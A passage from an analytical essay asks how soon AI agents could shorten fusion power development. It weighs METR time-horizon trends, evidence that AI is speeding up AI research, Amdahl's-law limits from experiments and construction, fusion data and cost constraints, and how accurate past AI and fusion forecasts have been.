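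On the other hand, a project may never need a 99% horizon of 1,000 person-years. No one could measure that horizon by timing one person, because the task would take longer than a lifetime. If agents split the work into short jobs and good checkers catch their mistakes, a horizon of a few weeks might be enough for much of the design. The extrapolation could then be too pessimistic about the parts of a plant that software can check.

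### Is real work like METR's tasks?

Agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, but they may be improving just as fast on both. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found similar rates of progress on the messier and tidier tasks. That is encouraging for optimists, although even the messier tasks were tidy compared with an engineering project.

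Evidence from Epoch AI partly supports the opposite view. Epoch looked for a speedup in four measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so developers can use them in reinforcement learning. Progress in other fields may be closer to the old seven-month pace than to the new one.

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI, which measured how often its agents finished tasks its researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the results for two task lengths.

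| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months.

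This supports the idea of fast exponential growth, but from a starting point about 12 times lower than METR's. If horizons started at 2.2 hours and doubled every five months, AI would be able to complete the illustrative 1,000-person-year project with a 50% success rate in about eight years, rather than five. Four percentages are too few for a precise forecast. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks changed, so its researchers may just have become better at choosing what to delegate, or they may have begun delegating harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

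Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much more skeptical conclusion from the same type of data. He estimates that METR's 80% horizon for the models OpenAI and Google use internally should be 33 times as long as it actually is at OpenAI and 41 times as long as it is at Google. By his estimates, the leading models of September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but the agents inside the two companies had horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

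The choice of an 80% success threshold probably exaggerates the gap. If 15% of the jobs researchers hand over were impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time. An agent that completed 94% of the possible jobs would score just under 80%, and its measured 80% horizon could be minutes. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum, but nobody can say how much of the gap impossible jobs explain without knowing how many there were. At 50% success, impossible jobs matter less, and the gap is closer to twelvefold.

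Fusion engineers would face impossible jobs too, and an agent that cannot recognize one is less useful. The average also doesn't show how much success varies between types of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models. In designing a plant, an agent might be good at monitoring simulations and poor at writing a new tritium transport code, although both jobs would take an engineer a day.

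### Will AI research speed itself up?

Assuming a steady doubling time could underestimate progress if AI improves the methods for building AI. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's data, found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI was probably the main reason. On benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, it estimated the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3 for capabilities overall, and reports that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

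Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The study was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at Anthropic could explain some of the speedup.

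Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold speedup is more important than it sounds. Capability depends on algorithms and on computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and computing matter equally:

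research effort = √(labor × computing)

If computing stays the same, doubling the effort takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For these reasons, Cotra's best guess is that AI now multiplies Anthropic's research labor by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

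A small experiment gives a lower but more direct figure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI, so it does not contradict a factor of ten. But it covers only one task, with a result that software can measure, and participants did not have to choose which program to improve.

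*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback between AI and AI research into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if each round of improvement shortens the next by more than growing difficulty lengthens it. If the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of improvements would fit into 40 months, unless something else stopped them. If each takes 10% longer than the last, progress slows even though AI is still helping.

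Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first step a great deal but the second only slightly. AI has already produced about a twofold speedup without running out of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

The present evidence cannot settle this, because models that give similar speedups for a modest increase in labor can give very different ones for a large increase. In Cotra's model, ten times the labor makes research 3.2 times as fast. If instead 20% of research time is spent waiting for experiments, which more labor cannot shorten, ten times the labor makes research 3.6 times as fast. The two results are hard to distinguish in practice. With 1,000 times the labor, however, Cotra's model gives a speedup of 32, while the model with waiting can never exceed five.

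Daniel Kokotajlo thinks an explosion in AI capability is likely soon, and Ege Erdil doubts it. In the debate Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, much of their disagreement was about what would happen with far more AI labor than anyone has yet tried. They can disagree about this even if both accept that AI research has sped up.

The AI companies' reports give Erdil's side some support. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. But it expected overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was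 substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

There are also signs that human judgment may not remain a bottleneck for long. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within months, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

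The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research now is strong, but the evidence that the speedup will keep feeding itself is weaker. Even mild feedback would matter for the fusion extrapolation. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach a 50% horizon of 1,000 person-years in about two and a half years instead of five, whereas if each took 10% longer, it would take 11 years. The fall in doubling time from seven months to under four favors the earlier date, but in Epoch's data, an important speedup came in 2024, well before agents were doing much of the research.

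## How much of a fusion project must wait for experiments and construction?

Even an agent that could do 1,000 person-years of engineering would have to wait while people built machines and ran experiments. The more of a project is this physical work, the less a faster designer can shorten it.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the running time. The same reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any project. If a share *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

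1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose theory, simulation and engineering design take up 40% of a ten-year fusion project. Experiments, manufacturing, licensing and construction take up the rest. If AI makes the theory, simulation and design ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast and takes 6.4 years. Making them infinitely fast would cut the total to 6 years, saving only about five more months. Shortening the rest of the project by a tenth would save about seven months.

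The 40% is an assumption, but the history of SPARC, the test tokamak of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), suggests it is not far off. CFS was founded in 2018 and expects SPARC's first plasma in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Mumgaard (2025) told investors and partners in *Our Fusion Future* that work on the machine started in 2021. So three of the nine years came before construction, and CFS spent part of them building a prototype magnet. Design work continued after 2021, but it delayed completion only when the builders had to wait for it.

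### What designers have to wait for

Physicists need a machine that can produce a burning plasma, and such machines take years to build. CFS designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) says the company will begin with a weak "first plasma" and gradually raise the power until the machine passes Q = 1. ITER, a much larger international tokamak in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for at least 400 seconds. Neither machine has run yet, and neither will generate electricity. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that some researchers want results from an operating reactor before they accept CFS's predictions for ARC, its planned power plant.

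Tests of wall materials are harder to hurry. Their minimum length is roughly

test time = planned life of the wall ÷ how much faster the facility does the damage

If a wall has to last five years and a test facility damages samples twice as fast as the plant would, the test takes two and a half years. Researchers then have to examine the radioactive samples, and if the alloy has failed, they start again with another. They can't simply shorten the test by using a higher rate of neutrons, because displaced atoms would have less time to move back into place and the damage might look different. The tests need an intense source of neutrons with the energies that fusion produces. Spain is building one near Granada, called IFMIF-DONES, but it will not start operating until the 2030s. For now, researchers use fission reactors, whose neutrons have less energy and create less helium inside steel.

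Some of this testing will probably happen in the first power plants. The technical objectives of STEP, the planned British prototype, include qualifying materials and components under fusion conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *Bids invited for construction of UK prototype fusion plant* (2026). The plant should start by 2040. An AI system could choose better alloys for it, but no one would know before 2045 how they behave after five years of neutron exposure.

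Breeding tritium also needs a neutron source, aimed at lithium. The UK Atomic Energy Authority runs a program of such experiments, LIBRTI, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) became its first international partner in July 2026, according to the company's *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026). Small experiments can show how much tritium a neutron makes in a given material, but not whether a full-size blanket, with its pipes and gaps, supplies a plant with fuel year after year. STEP's work on breeding tritium is at an early stage. In November UK Fusion Energy, the company that will build STEP, invited bids to lead work on the blanket and the fuel cycle, under contracts of £20 million each. Work should begin in April 2027 and last two to four years.

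Magnets are a more encouraging case. CFS proved its first large prototype in 2021 and a second type, for rapidly changing currents, in 2024. It installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets in January 2026 and had tested 13 by late August. One of its engineers had worried that magnets from the production line would perform inconsistently, but told Shankland that the 13 were "basically the same thing". CFS took about five years to go from one good prototype to most of a set. The next set should come faster, since the factory now exists. In September, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced a large order of superconducting tape to speed up ARC, before SPARC had produced any plasma.

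Licensing can be fairly quick, at least in one American state. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive by-products, which are lighter than its rules for fission reactors. Type One Energy, which plans a 400-megawatt stellarator plant in Tennessee, applied to the state in January 2026. Tennessee's own fusion rules took effect in June, and the company had its license by 1 September, about eight months after applying, according to *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (World Nuclear News, 2026). The company plans full start-up in 2034. Its chief executive called the license "initial", so others may follow. Europe is further behind. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants its regulatory, industrial and financial framework for commercial plants in place by 2034.

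Construction takes the longest. ITER has been under construction since 2010. Its vacuum vessel consists of nine steel sectors, each more than 14 meters high. In July 2026, more than 100 people took 30 hours to move the sixth sector and its magnets into place. Seven were in place by the end of November, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027 (Xinhua, *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정*, 2026). Twelve robots then have to weld the sectors into one vessel without warping it (Hochwarth, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, 2026). ITER's first fusion experiments are due in 2035, about eight years after the last sector goes in, and none of that wait is expected to be for designing the reactor.

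### Where the main projects stand

| Project | Purpose | Date as of late 2026 | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Test tokamak for ARC | First plasma in 2027 | 2025 |
| ARC | 400-megawatt power plant | Power to the grid in the early 2030s | The same in July 2025 |
| STEP | British prototype plant, over 100 megawatts | Operating by 2040 | Early 2040s, in one account from April 2026 |
| ITER | International experiment | Fusion with deuterium alone in 2035 | First plasma in 2018, then 2025 |

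SPARC's schedule has slipped again, though not by much. In January, CFS expected the machine to be nearly complete by the end of 2026. By the summer, CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was roughly 80% built and that construction would end in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. He had put it at 60% in July 2025. At that pace, the remaining 20% would take until about July 2027, near the late end of his range. The percentages are the company's own, and the last 20% may well take longer than the previous 20% because the machine is complicated.

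SPARC's date has slipped while ARC's has stayed the same, which leaves less time between them. If ARC takes six years to build, as SPARC will have, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) would have to start in 2027 to finish in 2033. SPARC should produce its first plasma at about the time construction starts in 2027, so engineers could not yet have learned much from it. CFS will have to build ARC faster than SPARC, start before SPARC's results are in, or finish after 2033. ARC is still in permitting, and the $1 billion that CFS raised in the summer will not pay for all of it. CFS's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* describes the plant's design as preconceptual, the first of the four usual stages. Faster thinking could matter a great deal to ARC because so much engineering remains and there is so little time to do it.

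World Nuclear News gives 2040 as the latest start date for STEP, while a Google DeepMind essay from April gives the early 2040s. ITER's assembly was almost six months ahead of schedule in July, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but its managers announced that schedule in 2024, after the project had missed two earlier ones. ITER's cost has also risen, and Feore reports that Europe's share alone went up by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion, a private company, has begun to hedge about when it will sell electricity.

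### The shortage of fusion data

Slow experiments also limit the data from which AI can learn about fusion. *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), a study for Google DeepMind based on interviews with 25 experts, reports that most researchers run their experiments at only about ten leading facilities worldwide. These facilities produce plenty of raw measurements, but someone has to correct sensor errors and mark events such as disruptions before a model can learn much from them. The well-checked datasets may contain as few as several hundred or a few thousand "shots", or individual runs of a machine.

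Those shots also cover only a narrow range of conditions, far from those of a power plant, because running a tokamak is so expensive that scientists prefer experiments that are unlikely to fail.

The largest missed opportunity is probably the data from JET, a European tokamak near Oxford that ran for 40 years and closed in 2023 after a record-breaking final round of experiments. Most of the data are raw, and some of the most useful knowledge is in scientists' logbooks. The data are not open, and companies generally can't use them. One expert described them to Griffin and colleagues as a "stranded asset". Opening the data may require agreement from Euratom, which paid for JET; EUROfusion, which managed the science; and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the machine.

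Simulations could fill some of the gaps, but most scientists run a simulation to answer a single question rather than to build a training set. The codes are finicky, and many contain settings that users adjust partly by judgment. When a simulation and an experiment disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong. A better AI model might help determine this, but it would often need a new experiment.

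Griffin and colleagues want the owners of JET's experimental data to release at least 30% of it by 2028. They also propose a competition to predict disruptions in future experiments, and AI tools to help people label old data. Google DeepMind has an interest in this advice because it would benefit from open data, as would most of its competitors. Much of the data shortage looks fixable within a few years, because the measurements exist and the obstacles are mainly permission, money and a lack of software engineers. Releasing old data can't fix the rest, because no archive contains measurements of a magnetically confined burning plasma or of a blanket that has run for a year.

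### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Amodei addressed this problem directly in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay with his forecast for medicine. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. He suggested asking the same about intelligence, and listed five things that can limit what more of it achieves:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines run at their own pace;
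- a lack of data;
- complexity, since some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead;
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and fear of new technology;
- the laws of physics.

All five apply to fusion. Complexity may matter least, because a designer needs to know how much heat turbulence carries out of a plasma on average, not where each swirl goes. The lack of data probably matters most. Amodei's example is particle physics, where clever people have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. He doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The example fits fusion well if a tokamak takes the place of the accelerator.

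Yet Amodei is optimistic because he thinks these limits loosen with time. He thinks AI will be held up at first but can later find ways around the obstacles, for example by inventing an experiment that gives the same information sooner. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months, since the effect was large and obvious. A fusion machine with a wide margin should likewise need fewer experiments to show that it works. CFS makes a version of this argument for SPARC. Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at the company, told Shankland that Q = 1 is not an extremely difficult target for a machine designed to reach 10.

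Narayanan and Kapoor started from the history of technology instead. *AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that each move at their own pace: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had learned by trial and error to rearrange whole factories around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They think the need to learn from real use also slows developers, as with self-driving cars.

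Their essay is about adopting AI, but an AI-designed fusion plant would need two kinds of adoption. Engineers would first have to trust an AI system's calculations, and then power companies would have to trust fusion. Power companies could be slow to adopt fusion even if a person had designed the plant.

Optimists and skeptics both expect the outside world to slow AI down at first. For fusion, they disagree about how many rounds of building and testing remain and whether better thinking can reduce that number.

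### Can AI shorten the waiting?

Amdahl's law assumes that the physical work stays the same. Optimists have four reasons to expect it to shrink.

Optimists argue that better simulation means fewer experiments. The effect could be large if it removed a whole machine from the sequence. Suppose cheap fusion power is three machines away, and each takes ten years, including four years of thinking. The total is 30 years. Tenfold faster thinking would cut each machine to 6.4 years and the total to 19.2 years. If better simulation also made one machine unnecessary, the total would fall to 12.8 years.

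Some evidence supports the modest version of this argument. Surrogate models already let engineers compare far more designs before they build anything, and planning software saves CFS time in preparing SPARC's experiments. But nobody has yet shown that AI can replace an experimental machine. CFS had sophisticated simulations of its magnets and still built two large prototypes, and it is building SPARC to find out whether its plasma models are right. If SPARC behaves as the models predict, the case for skipping steps later will be much stronger. If it doesn't, designers will know that the models need more experiments.

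The second argument, that better designs are easier to build, has the best evidence, although that evidence doesn't come from AI. SPARC and ITER are both supposed to produce at least ten times as much fusion power as the heating they receive. ITER will have taken 25 years from the start of construction to its first fusion experiments, and SPARC about six. CFS has raised about $4 billion in total, a small fraction of Europe's contribution to ITER. SPARC is faster and cheaper to build mainly because its magnets are stronger. A stronger field holds a plasma in a smaller space, and World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) compares SPARC's size to that of existing medium-sized machines.

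The comparison somewhat overstates SPARC's advantage, since ITER divides its manufacturing among seven partners, aims to sustain its plasmas for much longer, and does not rely on the newer superconductor. SPARC also has yet to work. Still, the comparison suggests that a good idea can remove years of construction. If an AI system found another idea as good, the assumption behind the example's six-year limit would no longer hold. That idea might still have to wait for manufacturing, as the magnets did until manufacturers could make long lengths of the superconducting tape.

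The third reply is to try many options at once. More than 30 companies are already working on fusion, and AI could give each of them more designs to choose from. If each of ten approaches had a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With three approaches it would be 49%. But the approaches are not independent, because most of them need tritium and walls that can survive fusion neutrons, and a problem with either could stop several companies at once. Testing in parallel is cheap for metal samples, if a neutron source has room for them, but very expensive for whole machines. AI makes the machines cheaper to design, but most of the construction cost remains.

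The fourth reply, that robots will speed up construction, has the weakest evidence. ITER's welding robots show that machines can do some demanding jobs on a fusion site, but they are there to do one task precisely and have not made ITER quick to build. So far, practice has helped more. The crew that took 30 hours to install the sixth sector in July needed about 24 for the seventh in November, and the ITER Organization credits experience for the faster pace. General-purpose robots could speed up construction, and better AI would make them more likely. But robots good enough to build power stations would also change much else in the economy, so this reply is mainly a forecast about robotics.

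These replies suggest that the six-year floor could be lowered. In the ten-year example, removing a third of the physical work and making the thinking ten times as fast would shorten the project to 4.4 years, but not to months.

### Was design ever the main obstacle?

Designing the basic concept is probably not what delays tokamak projects. Physicists have built tokamaks since the 1950s, and ITER's builders have known for many years what they were trying to make. Brandon Sorbom, the chief science officer of CFS, recalls that everyone who knew plasma physics and saw the early plans for SPARC thought it would pass Q = 1, and worried only that CFS would be unable to build the magnets. Sorbom has an interest in remembering it that way, but CFS chose to spend its first years on magnets, which fits his account.

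Money was another obstacle. Fusion relied mainly on government funding until about five years ago, when large-scale private investment began. Pipe (2026) reports in *UK aims to build on fusion research record to establish industrial base* that British officials and companies still see a need for supply chains, skills, regulation and investment as well as the technology. AI could help train welders or write permit applications, but it would not remove the need to open factories.

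The answer is different for stellarators, whose twisted coils are so hard to design that computers have been essential. It is different again for engineering design, the thousands of drawings and specifications that builders work from. A fission project in Canada shows how much engineering design can matter. Ontario Power Generation is building a small reactor at Darlington, near Toronto, and admitted in November that it would miss its date of October 2030 and exceed its budget of 7.7 billion Canadian dollars. Decouple's *Ontario Power Generation (OPG) Acknowledges the West’s First SMR is Behind Schedule* (2026) reports that the company's main explanation was the supplier's unfinished engineering, which had left construction ahead of the drawings.

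Optimists can take encouragement from Darlington. If builders are waiting for drawings, faster design also shortens construction, and the share of thinking in Amdahl's formula is larger than it appears from the schedule. AI agents may soon do much of that design work well, provided someone checks it. A skeptic can point out that engineers have understood fission for more than 80 years and have built hundreds of reactors, yet a new one still runs late. The builders of the first fusion plant will have no such experience to draw on.

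AI is likely to help most with the search for better concepts and the enormous amount of detailed engineering that follows. The biggest unknowns between these stages are how materials and plasmas behave, and designers need measurements to resolve them.

### Could a working plant compete on cost?

A plant could work perfectly and still lose money. Fusion fuel costs little, so most of the price of the electricity comes from paying back the money that built the plant. Leaving out repairs and staff,

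cost per megawatt-hour = (construction cost × yearly return to investors) ÷ (power × 8,760 hours × share of the time it runs)

Suppose a 400-megawatt plant costs $4 billion and investors want 8% a year. The $4 billion is a guess, since CFS has said only that ARC will cost billions rather than tens of billions. If the plant runs 80% of the time, it has to earn about $114 per megawatt-hour to pay that return. If it runs half the time because robots keep replacing worn parts, it has to earn about $183. American power stations often sell electricity on wholesale markets for well under $100.

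Amdahl's law applies to costs as well as time. If design accounts for a tenth of the $4 billion, an AI system that did it for free would lower the price only from $114 to about $103. A design that halved construction costs would lower it to $57. The value of an AI designer therefore depends much less on saving engineers' salaries than on finding a plant that is cheaper to build and needs fewer repairs. It may be able to find one, but showing that the parts last takes years of operation.

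Prototypes are a poor guide to the eventual price. STEP's construction program could offer contractors up to £10 billion of work for a plant that may deliver little more than 100 megawatts. No customer would pay that price for a commercial plant. First machines are expensive, and the cost should fall as companies build more of them, but how far is unknown. Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that experts remain divided on how soon fusion could be commercial.

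An AI system that can design a better fusion plant can presumably also design better solar cells, batteries and fission reactors. Companies can test a battery in a laboratory within months, so fusion would have to compete with rivals that AI had improved sooner. Fusion needs little land and could supply power at night and in winter, and some customers may pay extra for that. But AI may produce an excellent fusion plant and also make cheap electricity available from other sources before anyone has built many copies of the plant.

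## How accurate have earlier forecasts about AI and fusion been?

Many earlier forecasts about AI and fusion can now be checked, unlike those for 2040. Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while the people building fusion machines have mostly underestimated how long their projects would take. An AI-designed fusion plant involves both fields, so a forecaster who starts from AI's record will give a much earlier date than one who starts from fusion's.

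### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. What they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

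Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI also met other forecasts for the end of 2026 early.

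| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

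The largest misses were in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. It happened in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. A week before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

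Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow part of the way back to the older trend, but it stayed on the faster one. He also misjudged how quickly low scores can rise. If a model's score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so models can score very low on a test shortly before they master it.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 and writes a newsletter on the subject. But his scoring counts against his own forecasts, and anyone can check the outcomes. A bigger problem is that most of the questions are about test scores and revenue, which have both grown very fast. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

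### Other scorecards give different answers

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the math benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing bugs in real software (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62%, 82%). They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

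So these forecasters could predict progress in mathematics, at least over one year. Most of them followed an AI newsletter, and half of all the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines earliest were no more accurate than the rest.

Public predictions have done much worse. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged 12 predictions about 2025 and found only one that was simply correct. Most overestimated AI. Taylor points out that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. Todd's main evidence, by contrast, comes from panels, where people who expect little answer the same questions as everyone else.

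One of the failed predictions came true within a year of its deadline, and another nearly did. One person had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and a model did so nine months after the year ended. Another person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score then was about 37%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November 2026. Strictly, both predictions were wrong, and a company that had spent money on the basis of either would have had to wait, but the delay hardly matters to somebody planning 20 years ahead.

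The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, also predicted progress somewhat too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, progress expected to take three years takes four. They were grading their own scenario, but they published the individual predictions and results.

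### Skeptics and optimists under the same rule

To be fair to both optimists and skeptics, a prediction should count as right only if it named something people could check, gave a date, and turned out as stated by that date. The table applies this test to some of the best-known predictions. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, Daniel Litt is a mathematician in Toronto, and Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has tracked his own predictions since 2018.

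| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Eric Schmidt | AI mathematicians of world class likely within a year | 2026 | Right, or a few months early |
| OpenAI | Only "very small discoveries" in 2026, larger ones from 2028 | 2026 | Too cautious |
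| Gary Marcus | No system can do more than four of ten hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus | AI companies' valuations could start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong for OpenAI |
| Daniel Litt | AI will not cheaply write number theory papers fit for a top journal | 2030 | Conceded by August 2026 |
| Rodney Brooks | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | End of 2027 | Almost certainly right |

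Amodei was right about the direction but early, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Altman's prediction is harder to judge because a few agents in a few offices might have satisfied it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a real estate website.

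The accuracy of a prediction seems to depend more on its subject than on which side made it. Optimists did well on mathematics and badly on office work, while skeptics did well on agents and robots but badly on mathematics and money. When Schmidt made his prediction, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Litt's bet was meant to run for five years, but Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded within 17 months.

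Marcus has the best score in the table, based on his own claim in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. Many of the 17, which appear in his *Review of past predictions*, were easy, though. Nine were that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or hallucinations. Predictions that things will stay the same are usually right over one year but usually wrong over thirty.

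Marcus's 2022 claim that AI might be "hitting a wall" is too vague to score. At the end of 2024 he considered himself proved right that "pure scaling" would run out. The best models have improved faster since then, but Anthropic credits better algorithms for most of the recent gains, and Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a much larger training run in the year after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025. Marcus may therefore have been right that one method would run out, but anyone who took this to mean that progress would stop was wrong. Altman's statement that artificial general intelligence will probably arrive "during this president's term" is also hard to score, because people could argue about the definition long after that term ends in January 2029.

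Brooks's predictions are precise, but many are of the form "no earlier than 2028", which is wrong only if the event happens sooner and would still be correct if it happened in 2090. Even so, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. For example, he had predicted that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that both companies in that business have paused their flights.

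One of the better tests of AI forecasts is still unresolved. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet that Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made in December 2024. It lists ten tasks, including writing bug-free programs of 10,000 lines, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for those odds to be fair.

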